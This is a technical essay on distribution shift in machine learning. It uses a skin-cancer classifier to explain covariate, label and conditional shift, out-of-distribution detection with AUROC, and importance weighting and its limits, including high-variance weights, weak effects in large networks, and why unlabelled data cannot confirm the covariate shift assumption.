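# Covariate shift and generative models as safeguards against out-of-distribution inputs, and how they fail

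## Training on one distribution and deploying on another

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data used to train a machine-learning system and the data it receives in use. Developers usually judge a system by its score on examples held back from training. That score reliably predicts later performance only if later data come from the same distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) call the assumption that they do the closed-world assumption, and warn that it breaks down once a system leaves controlled conditions.

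Our example is a classifier for a skin clinic. The input, $x$, is a magnified photograph of a pigmented spot. The label, $y$, is the correct diagnosis, either "melanoma" (a dangerous skin cancer) or "mole", which a laboratory determines by examining biopsy tissue. Training adjusts a function $f$ until $f(x)$ is close to $y$ on the training examples. A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong each prediction is. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

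The training examples come from a probability distribution over pairs of image and diagnosis, the training distribution $p_0$. The patients who later walk in come from the deployment distribution $p^*$. The expected loss, or risk, of $f$ under a distribution $p$ is its average loss over everything that $p$ can produce:

$$R_p(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] = \iint \ell(f(x),y)\,p(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

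*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) notes that computing this risk exactly would require data from every possible patient. Training instead minimises the average loss over a finite sample from $p_0$, but the risk that matters in the clinic is the risk under $p^*$.

Suppose the classifier errs on 5 percent of suspicious-looking spots and on 20 percent of ordinary-looking ones. If nine in ten training images look suspicious, its expected error under $p_0$ is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 6.5 percent. If the proportions are reversed at deployment, the same classifier errs on 18.5 percent of patients. Collecting more images from the original source would not reveal this higher error rate.

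### Four kinds of shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between training and deployment.

In **covariate shift**, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same (statisticians call an input variable a "covariate"). *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) gives an example. Doctors order a biopsy when a skin spot looks suspicious, so a training set with biopsy labels contains a larger share of suspicious-looking spots than doctors see in the clinic. If the doctors decide from the image alone, the mix of images differs between the training set and the clinic, but among spots that look exactly alike, the share of melanomas is the same in both.

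In **label shift**, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. For example, a research hospital might collect equal numbers of melanomas and moles, while only 2 percent of spots at the clinic are melanomas. If a ragged border appears in 60 percent of melanomas and 6 percent of moles in both places, a spot with a ragged border has a 91 percent chance of being melanoma in the research data but a 17 percent chance at the clinic. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct the model's probabilities with Bayes' rule, without changing the model.

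In **conditional shift**, $p(y\mid x)$ itself changes, so the same input calls for a different prediction. Label shift usually changes $p(y\mid x)$ too, as in the ragged border example, but one number per class describes that whole change. Conditional shift is harder to handle when, for instance, a second laboratory uses different criteria and diagnoses melanoma where the first would have reported a mole. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for that without strong assumptions or new labels.

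Selecting patients can produce conditional shift when the selection depends on a variable that nobody recorded. In a simulation by Dockès and colleagues, the task is to predict a tumour's volume from a CT scan, and the scan's brightness is the sum of the volume, the dose of contrast agent and some noise. Throwing out poor-quality scans gives covariate shift, because the choice depends only on the image. But under-recruiting patients who had a low dose gives conditional shift, because a given brightness then goes with a smaller tumour in the training data than in the wider population. The model will therefore tend to underestimate tumour volume.

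**Semantic shift** occurs when inputs belong to none of the training classes. For example, a patient may have a basal cell carcinoma, a different skin cancer from the one the classifier was trained to recognize. The classifier can only choose between its two training classes, so either answer is wrong.

Whether to expect covariate shift or label shift depends partly on the direction of causation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming covariate shift when $x$ causes $y$ and label shift when $y$ causes $x$. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift is the natural first guess in diagnosis. Assuming covariate shift there requires a specific reason, such as doctors choosing which patients to biopsy.

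### A clash in terminology

Inputs from any distribution other than $p_0$ are out-of-distribution (OOD). The large literature on detecting them often uses "covariate shift" loosely, for any change that leaves the labels intact. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write that "covariate shifts are label preserving" and give added noise and the replacement of photographs by cartoons as examples. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also count adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term when an image's category stays the same while its other features vary. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) defines it in terms of an image's fine detail,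 given its coarse structure.

A change that preserves labels can be covariate shift in the loose sense but not in the strict one, which requires $p(y\mid x)$ to stay fixed. Suppose the clinic buys a camera that darkens every picture. Each spot keeps its diagnosis, but an image that used to come from a dark spot now comes from a medium-brown one. The same image then calls for a different prediction. This is a conditional shift, and a correction that holds $p(y\mid x)$ fixed would go wrong.

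Even writers who adopt the strict definition sometimes misapply it. Hodge and colleagues state it correctly, but their list of causes of covariate shift includes a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that assumes Fahrenheit. A reading of 40 is a hot day in Celsius and a cold one in Fahrenheit, so $p(y\mid x)$ changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease of older men and used university students as its healthy controls, and calls this "extreme covariate shift". But the company had selected people by diagnosis as well as by age, so nearly all the older men in its samples had the disease, which would not be true of real patients. Unless a blood sample determines the diagnosis with certainty, $p(y\mid x)$ changed here too.

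The other terms are also used inconsistently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "conditional shift", "concept shift" and "concept drift" as synonyms, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a change in the relation between input and target.

| Term | Other names for the same thing | Other things that go by this term |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | population shift | any change that leaves labels intact |
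| Label shift | prior probability shift, target shift, prevalence shift | the arrival of new classes |
| Conditional shift | concept shift, concept drift, annotation shift | a change in $p(x\mid y)$ |
| Semantic shift | label shift | a changed relation between input and label |

### Two aims, and the danger of silent errors

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), a research agenda for preventing accidents with machine-learning systems, considers the case where developers have plenty of labelled data from the training distribution $p_0$ and little or none from the deployment distribution $p^*$. The system should often perform well on $p^*$, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person for help.

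The second aim accounts for much of the safety benefit. A doctor can catch a wrong diagnosis that comes with a warning, but one reported with 99 percent confidence goes into the patient's record unchecked. The group's example was a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings, which transcribes noisy speech very poorly and often reports high confidence anyway. They were more worried about agents, which act on their mistakes, and about safety checks that rely on learned components and can fail along with the rest of the system.

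Confidence remains a weak warning signal in recent systems. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put 200 radiology questions to 34 language models and measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same option when asked repeatedly. When the models had no reference text to consult, confidence averaged 94.9 percent on correct answers and 87.8 percent on wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient, a gap too small to help a reviewer much. The researchers were not studying distribution shift.

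A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often it is right. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new scanners and new patient populations. Classifiers that started from foundation models (large models with broad prior training) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. But the methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened it on data like the training data.

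### Measuring detection with AUROC

One way to pursue the second aim is to give every input a novelty score, which should be higher for less familiar inputs. The usual measure of how well such a score works is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, with ties counting as half.

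If four familiar images have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and three unfamiliar ones have scores of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, there are twelve pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. The unfamiliar image at 0.3 scores higher than two of the familiar ones, the image at 0.6 higher than three, and the image at 0.9 higher than all four. The unfamiliar image therefore scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Perfect separation gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank inputs the wrong way round. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged at every alarm threshold and takes the area under the curve.

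Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They scored each image's novelty by how far its internal features lay from those of the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected from chance, because the classifier could tell cats from trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

AUROC does not account for how rare OOD inputs are, which a clinic would want to know. If 10 images in 10,000 are OOD, a threshold that catches 90 percent of them and falsely flags 10 percent of ordinary images gives the clinic 9 true alarms and 999 false ones.

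AUROC also measures only ranking. When researchers use it to evaluate diagnoses, with sick and healthy patients in place of OOD and familiar inputs, a model can rank patients well and still give bad probabilities. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four hospital systems for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody changed the models. In the first six months, the AUROC of a system that predicted transfers to intensive care fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later to 0.71. (The ideal slope is 1; lower values mean that the predicted risks are too extreme.) Outcomes took one to three days to arrive for this system and two to eight weeks for another, so a hospital that relied on them would have noticed the loss of calibration late. Missing inputs and delayed data were visible immediately, and they tracked that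 loss more closely than changes in the patient population did.

Models also rank cases less accurately when they move to a new site. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, in which 81 percent did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in area under the curve.

### Two approaches and the verdict of 2016

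The first approach assumes covariate shift and corrects for it. It multiplies each training example's loss by an importance weight, the ratio $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that images common at the clinic but rare in the training set count more.

The second approach fits a generative model, which describes the distribution of the images, $p(x)$, or of images and diagnoses together, $p(x,y)$. A discriminative model instead models $p(y\mid x)$ directly. Developers can use a generative model to adapt a classifier to a new population, to flag unfamiliar inputs, or to keep an agent's actions close to recorded behaviour.

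"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) calls the covariate shift assumption very strong and also untestable, since nobody observes the labels it concerns at deployment. The paper treats untestability as the more serious problem, because a system that relies on a false assumption it cannot check can fail silently. It also notes that the importance weights vary wildly unless $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close.

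Generative models allow other assumptions, many of which the group considered easier to test. For example, if only the prevalence of melanoma has changed, the distribution of the clinic's new images must be a mixture of the old distributions of melanoma and mole images. Unlabelled images can provide evidence against this assumption.

The drawback, the group judged, was that generative approaches are even more fragile than discriminative ones when the model is misspecified, meaning that the model family does not contain the true distribution or the true function. A discriminative model of skin spots can ignore hair, lighting and skin tone where they have no bearing on the diagnosis, but a generative model has to describe them all, and errors in that description can affect the diagnosis. The group cited experiments in which generative models trained partly on unlabelled data performed very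 poorly for this reason. They thought highly expressive models might reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

This verdict predates most of the relevant evidence. According to Yang and colleagues, even the term "OOD detection" dates only from 2017. The earlier group's remarks on generative models were also about prediction under shift, so they leave open how well such models flag unfamiliar inputs or restrain an agent.

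## Reweighting training data when only the inputs change

Under covariate shift, the skin clinic's old labelled images still carry the right diagnoses, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions.

### The identity behind the method

The risk of a classifier $f$ at deployment is

$$R_{p^*}(f)=\iint \ell(f(x),y)\,p^*(y\mid x)\,p^*(x)\,dx\,dy$$

Covariate shift means that $p^*(y\mid x)=p_0(y\mid x)$, so the old conditional distribution can replace the new one. Multiplying and dividing by $p_0(x)$ then gives

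$$R_{p^*}(f)=\iint \ell(f(x),y)\,p_0(y\mid x)\,\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,p_0(x)\,dx\,dy=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_0}\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, where labels exist. The covariate shift assumption justifies replacing $p^*(y\mid x)$ with $p_0(y\mid x)$. Kimura and Hino (2024) give the same derivation in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Dividing by $p_0(x)$ requires $p_0(x)$ to be positive wherever $p^*(x)$ is. The reverse is unnecessary, because training inputs that never occur at deployment get a weight of zero.

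The classifier described earlier errs on 5 percent of suspicious-looking spots and 20 percent of ordinary-looking ones. Suspicious spots make up 90 percent of the training images and 10 percent of the clinic's, so each gets a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and each ordinary spot gets 0.9/0.1 = 9. The weighted error on the training distribution is 0.9 × 1/9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 × 20 = 18.5 percent, which equals the error rate at the clinic and can be calculated without diagnosing any new patients. To train a classifier for the clinic, developers minimise this weighted error over their training sample.

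Dockès and colleagues illustrate the support condition with a model that predicts heart failure from data on men only. No weighting can turn such data into a sample of the general population. If half the future patients are women, and the men are otherwise alike in both populations, every man's exact weight is 0.5. The weighted risk is then half the men's risk and omits the women's errors. The average weight of 0.5 instead of 1 would be a useful warning, but it is lost if the software rescales the weights to average 1.

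### When a model needs the weights

Weighting the training data changes what a model learns only if reducing its errors on some inputs increases them on others. Suppose the true relation is $y=x^2$, the training inputs follow $N(0,1)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the deployment inputs follow $N(1,1)$. A developer fits a straight line by least squares. The best line for the training inputs is flat, $y=1$, because the curve rises equally on both sides of zero. The best line for the deployment inputs is $y=2x$. At deployment, the flat line has a mean squared error of 7, and the sloping line has one of 2. With enough data, weighted training finds the sloping line. If the developer fitted a quadratic instead, weighted and unweighted training would both converge on $y=x^2$.

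Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that the ratio $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ is the best weight in the limit of large samples when a parametric model, which has a fixed number of parameters, is misspecified. If the model is well specified, uniform weights are best in that limit, and importance weights only add noise.

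The well-specified half has a short proof, which Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, sets out for a model that predicts a distribution $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ and has true parameter $\theta^*$. At any input $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(y\mid x)-\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ge 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The true parameter therefore does at least as well as any other at every input, and so under every mix of inputs.

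Flexible models can be misspecified too. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) studies kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves, depending on the kernel, a chosen measure of similarity between inputs. As the sample grows, the fitted function approaches the best approximation to the true function within the family the kernel allows. The weights determine where that approximation has to be close. Without weights, it is the best approximation under $p_0$, which may be poor under $p^*$ if, for example, the family contains only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. A richer family contains closer approximations, so the choice of weights matters less.

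Dockès and colleagues tested reweighting on real data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained models on 90,000 people to predict whether participants were smokers, then tested them on 9,000 people with a different mix of ages. Reweighting helped a linear model cope with the shift but made gradient boosting, a flexible method that adds up many small decision trees, perform worse. Gradient boosting also beat the linear model with or without the shift, so a developer who can use a flexible model may do better to choose one and leave the data unweighted.

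### Estimating the weights

Developers rarely know $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ and have to estimate it, usually from the training inputs and a batch of unlabelled deployment inputs.

The obvious method is to estimate the two densities separately and divide. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* warns that this tends to perform poorly, because density estimation is hard. Division amplifies estimation errors where training data are scarce. If $p_0(x)$ is 0.002 but is estimated as 0.001, the weight is twice what it should be.

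A classifier avoids the densities altogether. The developer labels every training input 0 and every deployment input 1, mixes them, and trains a classifier to output $g(x)$, the probability that an input came from deployment. With $n_0$ training inputs and $n_*$ deployment inputs, Bayes' rule gives

$$g(x)=\frac{n_*\,p^*(x)}{n_*\,p^*(x)+n_0\,p_0(x)}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad w(x)=\frac{n_0}{n_*}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}$$

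If there are 10,000 training images and 1,000 clinic images, an image with $g(x)=0.5$ gets a weight of 10. The formula needs well-calibrated probabilities, especially near 1. With samples of equal size, $g=0.99$ gives a weight of 99 and $g=0.999$ gives 999. A classifier that overfits by memorising which images came from the training set assigns them all a $g$ close to 0, so their weights don't reflect the shift.

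Kernel mean matching chooses the weights directly, so that the weighted training inputs resemble the deployment inputs on average. Matching only the average brightness of the clinic's images would leave many wrong sets of weights in the running. The method therefore uses a kernel $K$ to compare a very large collection of features at once, and minimises

$$\Big\|\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n_0} w_i\,K(x_i,\cdot)-\frac{1}{n_*}\sum_{j=1}^{n_*}K(x'_j,\cdot)\Big\|^2$$

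where the $x_i$ are training inputs and the $x'_j$ deployment inputs. With a Gaussian kernel, as Kimura and Hino explain, this matches all the moments of the two distributions (their means, variances and so on).

It is also possible to fit a function $g$ to the unknown ratio by least squares. That looks impossible without knowing $w$, but expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[(g(x)-w(x))^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[g(x)^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\big[g(x)\big]+\text{constant}$$

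where the middle term follows from the weighting identity. Both averages are easy to compute from unlabelled inputs.

Zhang, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, object to estimating the weights first and training the predictor afterwards. If the loss never exceeds $L$, they show that

$$\tfrac12 R_{p^*}(f)^2\le\big(\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[g(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)]\big)^2+L^2\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[(g(x)-w(x))^2\big]$$

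The usual procedure first chooses $g$ to make the last term small, then chooses $f$. Zhang and colleagues minimise the whole bound over $f$ and $g$ together, which allows some error in the weights if that makes the bound smaller. They report better results than the two-step methods on synthetic and benchmark data.

### Weighted validation and prediction sets

Developers also use weights to choose between models. Ordinary cross-validation trains on part of the data, measures the loss on the rest and repeats this with different splits. Under covariate shift, it favours models that do well on $p_0$. Multiplying each held-out loss by $w(x)$ gives an almost unbiased estimate of the risk under $p^*$, by the same identity as before, with a small bias because each model trains on slightly less than the full data. However, Kimura and Hino cite 2016 experiments by Kouw and Loog in which weighted estimates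 were consistently below the true error. Skewed weights could explain this, since most samples contain too few of the rare examples with very large weights.

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. It measures the model's errors on held-out labelled examples and makes the set wide enough to cover 90 percent of them. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends this to shifted inputs by counting each held-out error in proportion to its example's weight. If the new input's own weight is large compared with all the others, the set expands to include every possible answer. This is useful in a safeguard because it warns users that the model has no relevant experience with that input. But the guarantee holds only if the covariate shift assumption does, and *Conformal prediction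 beyond exchangeability* (2022) adds that the ratio used for the weights must be exact or closely approximated.

### How quickly the weights use up the data

Even exact weights can be nearly useless. Take $p_0=N(0,1)$ and $p^*=N(m,1)$, so that deployment shifts the inputs by $m$ standard deviations. Dividing one density by the other gives $w(x)=\exp(mx-m^2/2)$. The weights average 1, as they should, and their mean square is

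$$\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[w(x)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{2mx-m^2}\big]=e^{2m^2-m^2}=e^{m^2}$$

using the fact that $\mathbb{E}[e^{ax}]=e^{a^2/2}$ for a standard normal variable. The effective sample size of $n$ weighted examples is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[w(x)^2]}=n\,e^{-m^2}$$

This estimate treats the loss as unrelated to the weight, so it is a rule of thumb. The effective sample size is about 37 percent of the actual size at $m=1$ and only 1.8 percent at $m=2$. At $m=2$, half of all deployment inputs lie above 2, but only 2.3 percent of training inputs do, so about 23 of every 1,000 training examples carry half the total weight.

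The mean squared weights multiply across independent coordinates. If an input has 40 coordinates and each shifts by 0.5, the squared shifts add up to 40 × 0.25 = 10. The effective sample size is then $n\,e^{-10}$, or about 45 for a million examples. This shift is hard to see in any single coordinate. Telling training inputs from deployment inputs by one coordinate gives an AUROC of only 0.64, compared with 0.99 when using all 40.

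A change in spread can do more damage than a change in the mean. For $p^*=N(0,s^2)$, the same calculation gives a mean squared weight of $1/(s\sqrt{2-s^2})$ when $s^2<2$. When $s^2\geq 2$, the integral diverges and the weights have infinite variance. At $s^2=2$, the standard deviation of the deployment inputs is only 41 percent larger than that of the training inputs. The weighted average still converges to the right answer, but it can jump whenever a rare, heavily weighted example appears, and the usual error bars no longer apply.

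| Deployment distribution, when training inputs follow $N(0,1)$ | Mean squared weight | Effective share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| $N(1,1)$ | 2.7 | 37% |
| $N(2,1)$ | 55 | 1.8% |
| 40 coordinates, each $N(0.5,1)$ | 22,026 | 0.005% |
| $N(0,0.25)$ | 1.5 | 66% |
| $N(0,1.5)$ | 1.2 | 87% |
| $N(0,1.9)$ | 2.3 | 44% |
| $N(0,2)$ or wider | infinite | none |

All these distributions share the same support, so meeting the support condition does not prevent the problem here. Reweighting is much safer when the training data is spread more widely than the deployment data than when it is spread more narrowly. The effective sample size that a developer computes from a sample can also mislead, because it can never fall below 1 and it looks adequate if the sample happens to contain none of the heavily weighted inputs. The problem is more severe for an agent that acts over many steps, because the ratios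 multiply along the whole trajectory.

### Trading accuracy for stability

Shimodaira's own remedy was to flatten the weights by using $w(x)^\lambda$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian example, flattening has a simple meaning: training with $w(x)^\lambda$ amounts to training for $N(\lambda m,1)$ instead of $N(m,1)$. With $m=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the effective sample size rises from 1.8 to 37 percent of $n$, but the model is now fitted to a population only half as far away as the real one. An alternative is the relative weight, which compares $p^*$ with a mixture of the two distributions:

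$$\phi(x)=\frac{p^*(x)}{\alpha\,p^*(x)+(1-\alpha)\,p_0(x)}$$

The weight can never exceed $1/\alpha$. Developers can also clip the weights at some maximum, and Gogolashvili and colleagues show that a well-chosen maximum can speed up convergence.

Most earlier theory assumed either that the weights have an upper limit or that the developer knows them exactly. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. Their method estimates the relative weight $\phi$, caps it just below $1/\alpha$, and converts it back with $w=(1-\alpha)\phi/(1-\alpha\phi)$. The cap rises as the sample grows, so in the limit it stops distorting the weights. They prove that the resulting regression error shrinks at nearly the best rate any method could achieve, but the guarantee requires a lot of unlabelled data. To cover every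 degree of smoothness they consider in the target function, $n$ labelled examples require about $n^{\beta}$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, where $\beta$ is at least $1+1/(2\iota)$ and $\iota$ measures how smooth $\phi$ is. Ignoring constants, 10,000 labelled examples require 100 million unlabelled inputs from each distribution when $\phi$ is as rough as the theory allows ($\iota=1/2$), and 100,000 when $\iota=2$.

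The theorem's use in practice is limited by its requirement that the weights have a finite moment of some order above 2. This excludes weights with infinite variance, as in the Gaussian example with $s^2\ge 2$. The theorem also assumes that the model family contains the true function, which limits it further. Liu and colleagues leave the misspecified case open, although weighting is needed most there according to Shimodaira's result.

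Another way to save data is to ignore shifts that are irrelevant to the label. If the clinic's new camera adds a wider border to each picture, the weights will vary with the border and lose precision with no benefit. In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) train a network to compress each input into a few numbers that predict the label, and estimate the weights from those numbers. In the 40-coordinate example, if only four coordinates affect the label, the relevant squared shifts add up to 1 and the effective sample size rises from 0.005 percent to 37 percent of $n$.

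Compressing the inputs also improves their error bound. With $n$ training examples, the bound shrinks as $n^{-b/(2b+d)}$ instead of $n^{-b/(2b+p)}$, where $p$ is the number of input dimensions, $d$ is the number after compression, and $b$ measures smoothness. If $b=2$, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data with $d=5$, and $2^{52}$ times as much with $p=100$. Across six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants that Jiao and colleagues compared. The improved bound assumes that the compressed version keeps everything relevant to the label. If it doesn't, inputs that need different predictions can become indistinguishable. A change in how often each occurs then changes the distribution of labels given the compressed input, which is a conditional shift.

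### Weights in large neural networks

Importance weights may have no lasting effect on a large network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images that a network classified as dogs bore no clear relation to them. Networks trained with different importance weights agreed about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, each restored part of the effect. Dropout, which randomly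 switches off units during training, did not. These experiments weighted examples by class, which corrects for label shift rather than covariate shift.

A network with enough parameters can classify every training example correctly, so it has no errors to trade off. Training nevertheless continues to reduce the loss by pushing the scores further in the right direction. Let $z$ be the score for the correct class of an example. For large $z$, the standard cross-entropy loss behaves like $e^{-z}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

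$$w\,e^{-z}=e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as lowering the score by 5.5, and this fixed amount becomes negligible as scores grow without limit. The boundary of a linear classifier approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends only on where the examples lie, so counting an example 256 times does not move it.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that weights leave this limit unchanged and that training approaches it very slowly. For linear classifiers, their bound on the distance to the limit is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Weights can make a real difference before training gets close to the limit, and their effect lasts where a linear model cannot separate the classes.

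Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that importance weighting fails because of the loss function rather than the size of the network. They replace the loss's exponential tail with a polynomial one, such as $1/z$. An example with a weight of 256 then needs a score 256 times as high as an example with a weight of 1 to reach the same weighted loss, however large the scores grow. In tests on imbalanced classes and on shifts between subgroups, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by as much as 9 percent in accuracy. However, their theory requires roughly the cube of the usual weight, so the weighted loss no longer estimates the deployment risk.

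Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion for regression with squared loss. ("ERM", empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.) In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. When those inputs are linearly independent, only one solution reachable this way fits all the data, and weighted and unweighted training both end there. For very wide networks, the two solutions are nearly the same. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. Zhai and colleagues suggest new loss functions as one remedy, so their result is compatible with that of Wang's group.

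The proofs by Xu's and Zhai's groups hold for any fixed, positive, bounded weights, so they also apply to covariate shift. Fewer experiments have tested covariate shift directly. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small project, found that weighting made little difference to accuracy in three covariate shift experiments, though its datasets may have been unsuitable.

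Weighted validation still works because the identity holds for any fixed classifier, regardless of how it was trained. Weighted losses on held-out images can therefore estimate how well a large network will do at the clinic, provided the effective sample size is large enough.

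## What unlabelled data can and cannot confirm

Importance weighting relies on the covariate shift assumption. The clinic soon has thousands of new images without diagnoses, but its developers cannot check the assumption with such images, however many they collect.

### Two hospitals with the same data

A hypothetical model predicts a disease from a patient's age group. In its training data, 80 percent of patients are younger and 20 percent are older. The disease affects 10 percent of the younger patients and 30 percent of the older ones. Two hospitals adopt the model. At both, 80 percent of patients are older, and the risk for younger patients is still 10 percent. The risk for older patients is still 30 percent at the first hospital, which makes this a covariate shift, but 60 percent at the second, which makes it a conditional shift.

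Before either hospital has tested anyone for the disease, the model's developers have only the training data and a list of new patients' ages. These data have the same distribution at both hospitals, so any procedure that uses only these data must behave the same way at both, apart from chance. A check that detected the problem at the second hospital 90 percent of the time would also raise a false alarm at the first 90 percent of the time. Importance weighting estimates that 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 percent of patients have the disease at each hospital, but the true figure at the second is 50 percent.

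The argument works for any kind of input. The probability of drawing the unlabelled inputs $x'_1,\dots,x'_n$ is $\prod_j p^*(x'_j)$, which does not contain $p^*(y\mid x)$, so every possible relation between input and label fits the unlabelled data equally well.

In this example, a few labels would be enough to tell whether the risk has doubled. Suppose each hospital tests 40 randomly chosen older patients and concludes that it has doubled if at least 18 have the disease. The first hospital would reach the wrong conclusion about 3 percent of the time and the second about 2 percent. Images are harder, because there are far more kinds of spot than age groups. Forty biopsies can check the average risk across a group of spots, but that average could stay the same while the risk rose for some kinds of spot and fell for others.

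### The assumption depends on which variables were recorded

Suppose a lopsided spot is melanoma in 40 percent of patients over 60 and in 10 percent of younger ones. These rates are the same at the research hospital that supplied the training data and at the clinic. Half of the research hospital's patients with such spots are over 60, compared with 90 percent of the clinic's. If age is one of the model's inputs, this is covariate shift. If nobody recorded age, a lopsided spot has a 25 percent chance of being melanoma in the training data and a 37 percent chance at the clinic, which is a conditional shift.

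In general, if $z$ stands for the variables that developers keep and $u$ for those they drop,

$$p(y\mid z)=\sum_u p(y\mid z,u)\,p(u\mid z)$$

Covariate shift in the full set of variables fixes the first factor. The second factor belongs to the input distribution and can change freely.

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows when covariate shift still holds after variables are dropped. The remaining variables $z$ must be sufficient, which means that the dropped variables $u$ add nothing to the prediction in the training distribution: $p_0(y\mid z)=p_0(y\mid z,u)$. If $z$ is sufficient, covariate shift in the full set of variables also holds in $z$ for every deployment distribution whose support lies within that of $p_0$. If $z$ is not sufficient, it fails in $z$ for at least one such distribution. For example, suppose a clinic takes the training population but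 admits only people over 60. Selecting people by their inputs does not change $p(y\mid z,u)$, so this is covariate shift in the full set. For it to hold after age is dropped, the melanoma rate among the over-60s must match what the other variables predict. If the same is true of every group that can be selected by its inputs, the dropped variables carry no extra information about $y$.

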